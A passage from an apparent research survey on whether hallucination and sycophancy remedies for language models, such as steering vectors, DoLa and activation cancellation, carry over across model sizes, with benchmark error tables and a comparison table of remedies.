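The last row does measure answers, but the changes are tiny. Yocam and colleagues set aside the results for the two smaller models because they start near chance, but take LLaMA's four additional correct answers as a sign that the method needs a certain model size. Phi-3-mini and LLaMA both started with 29 correct answers, so the same objection applies to LLaMA's result. On the same questions, LLaMA gave eight more correct answers with DoLa, although Da Silva and colleagues found no gain from DoLa for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA. A sample of 100 questions is too small to settle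 whether the method needs a certain model size or whether DoLa helps.

The method left perplexity on ordinary text identical to four digits in all three models, probably because it hardly ever acted on that text. If so, this apparent absence of side effects is weak evidence about what happens when it does act. A more basic problem is that the three models come from different families and differ in training data, design and whether they learned to follow instructions, so any trend across them may have nothing to do with size.

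### Which errors remain in larger models

The case for a remedy also depends on which errors a larger model still makes. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,448 items that separates four kinds of error. It compares 24 models, including two sizes of Llama 3, with no remedy applied. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Kind of error | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
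|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated knowledge | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| Missing knowledge | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Reasoning | 54.0 | 37.5 |
| Following instructions | 32.5 | 15.8 |

The 70B model made 60% fewer errors on items about missing knowledge, many of which concern invented names, private facts or recent events. It made only 11% fewer on items where a model tends to have stored something false or to confuse two similar things. If other model families show the same pattern, larger models need less help with unfamiliar names but nearly as much with false beliefs. A remedy that only brings out stored knowledge would not correct those beliefs, because what the model has stored is wrong.

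Wu and colleagues tested remedies in only one model size, Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can't show how the benefit changes with size. Any comparison should also include side effects. In their tests, fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning lowered mathematical errors from 95.0% to 89.1%, but raised errors caused by wrong knowledge from 43.2% to 67.0% and errors in following instructions from 35.3% to 61.9%. Using three worked examples in the prompt instead of one changed every rate by less than 0.3 percentage points.

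### Whether settings carry over

Relative depth looks like the most promising setting to reuse across model sizes, though it doesn't always transfer. In the cancellation experiments, hallucinations were easiest to detect between 46% and 53% of the way through each model. For refusal in Llama 2, steering worked best at about 40% of the depth in all three sizes. In *PRISM* (a steering method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) chose the layer that best predicted unsafe use of software tools. In Llama 3.1, this layer moved later, from 26 of 32 (81% of the depth) in the 8B model to 78 of 80 (98%) in the 70B. In Ministral 3, it moved earlier, from 21 of 34 (62%) in the 8B model to 20 of 40 (50%) in the 14B.

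Strength is harder to reuse because activations differ in scale between models. A vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 10 considerably but barely affects one of length 100. Bonás and colleagues therefore multiplied the strength by a measure of the typical activation at that layer. This makes strengths easier to compare between models, but the researchers still searched for a new strength in each larger model.

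The number of heads or components varies too. FAITH switched off more heads in the 13B model than in the 7B. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it combined 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Settings from a small model are a sensible starting point for a search in a larger one, but these results don't justify skipping that search.

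### Mapping a vector into a larger model

A steering vector from a small model has too few numbers to add to a larger model's activations. To convert it, researchers run both models on the same texts and look for a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ that predict the larger model's activation from the smaller one's:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx W h_{\text{small}} + b$$

A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so the constant cancels:

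$$(W\mu_{\text{true}} + b) - (W\mu_{\text{false}} + b) = W(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}) = Wv$$

Suppose the small model's activations have two numbers, the large model's have three, and the best matrix turns $(x, y)$ into $(x, y, x+y)$. The vector (3, −1) from the earlier steering example becomes (3, −1, 2). The matrix can't produce (0, 0, 1), because the third number is always the sum of the other two. A mapped vector therefore can't represent a distinction that exists only in the larger model.

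Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such a matrix exists whenever two models share a tokenizer and have similar training data. They argue that both models then learn parts of a common set of features. To test this, they mapped steering vectors from Google's Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B and report that the vectors kept their effects. In their example, a mapped vector makes the larger model write about dogs.

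Bonás and colleagues mapped vectors for unsafe tool use from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, from Ministral 3 8B to 14B, and from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B. They fitted the mapping matrix only on harmless requests, so the larger model's own unsafe behaviour didn't influence it. They report successful transfer to models of up to 70B. They chose the layer and strength again for each larger model, so their results are evidence that the vector can be mapped, but not that those settings can be reused. They also cite Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mapped safety interventions from smaller to larger models.

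These experiments concern a topic of conversation and unsafe behaviour, so they don't show whether a vector against factual errors would still work after conversion. A direct test would compute the difference between true and false answers in Llama 3.1 8B, map it to the 70B, and compare it with a vector computed in the 70B and with a random one. The test should include both true and false premises, since a mapped vector might carry over the small model's tendency to over-correct.

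Fitting the matrix requires access to the larger model's activations, and anyone with that access could compute a vector directly in the larger model, which limits how much work mapping saves. The method is most useful when the larger model rarely makes the error in question, because computing a vector requires examples of both good and bad answers, and a small model can produce many more bad ones.

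### Remedies by size

The table lists models from smallest to largest, so the last one named is the largest in which researchers tried the remedy. An empty cell under "Cue" means the tests did not isolate a cue. Any other empty cell means the results described above do not include that comparison.

| Remedy | Cue | Sizes tested | Same family? | Benefit in larger models | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
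| Training on FalseQA | False premise | OPT 350M to 2.7B; T5 and MACAW up to 11B | Yes, three families | Higher accuracy after training | True premises and ordinary questions flagged |
| Synthetic data | User's opinion | Flan-PaLM 8B, 62B, 540B | Yes | Fails at 8B, works from 62B | MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard |
| CASAL | Unfamiliar names | OLMoE 7B, an image model of 7B, Llama-3.1-8B | No | | Known questions, MMLU, GSM8K |
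| KSHSeek | | GPT-2 124M, 350M, 774M; TinyLlama 1.1B | GPT-2 only | No reliable change | A second set of questions |
| Context-aware decoding | Passage or saying that conflicts with the answer | Up to 30B | Yes, four families | Larger gain in 4 of 8 comparisons | Unaltered passages |
| DoLa | False premise, at 7B and 13B only | Up to Qwen 2 72B | Yes, several families | Similar gains on false premises; none in newer families at either size | Uninformative answers |
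| Induced hallucinations | | Llama-2-chat 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes | Larger gain | Requests answered, at 7B |
| FAITH | False premise | Llama-2-chat 7B, 13B | Yes | Smaller share of errors removed | |
| Attention Sink | Negation | Six models of about 7B | No | | Positive prompts |
| Correction of copying heads | Persuasive argument | Qwen3 4B, OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3 12B | No | | Prompts without the argument |
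| Reduced attention to a belief | Expression of belief | Ten models, 3B to Llama 3.3 70B | Yes, three families | No clear trend | Questions about facts |
| Instruction not to check facts | Expression of belief | The same ten models | Yes, three families | Larger share of errors removed in Llama: 55%, 84%, 100% | |
| Worked examples with reasoning | Negation | Several sizes from the GPT-3 era | Yes, four families | Higher accuracy | |
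| Reasoning before the answer | False claim in a request | Qwen 3 8B, 32B | Yes | Weakens the cue at 8B, hardly at 32B | True claims |
| Steering in *HACK* | Style of prompt | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | No | | Correct answers lost |
| CDS and DPA | Task framing | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | No | | MMLU-Pro |
| Contrastive activation addition | Refusal only | Llama 2 chat 7B, 13B, 70B | Yes | Smaller effect | |
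| ACT | | LLaMA 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Yes | More true answers at every size, with the smallest gain in useful ones at 65B | Uninformative answers |
| Adaptive Activation Cancellation | | OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini 3.8B, LLaMA 3-8B | No | Unclear | Perplexity, MMLU |
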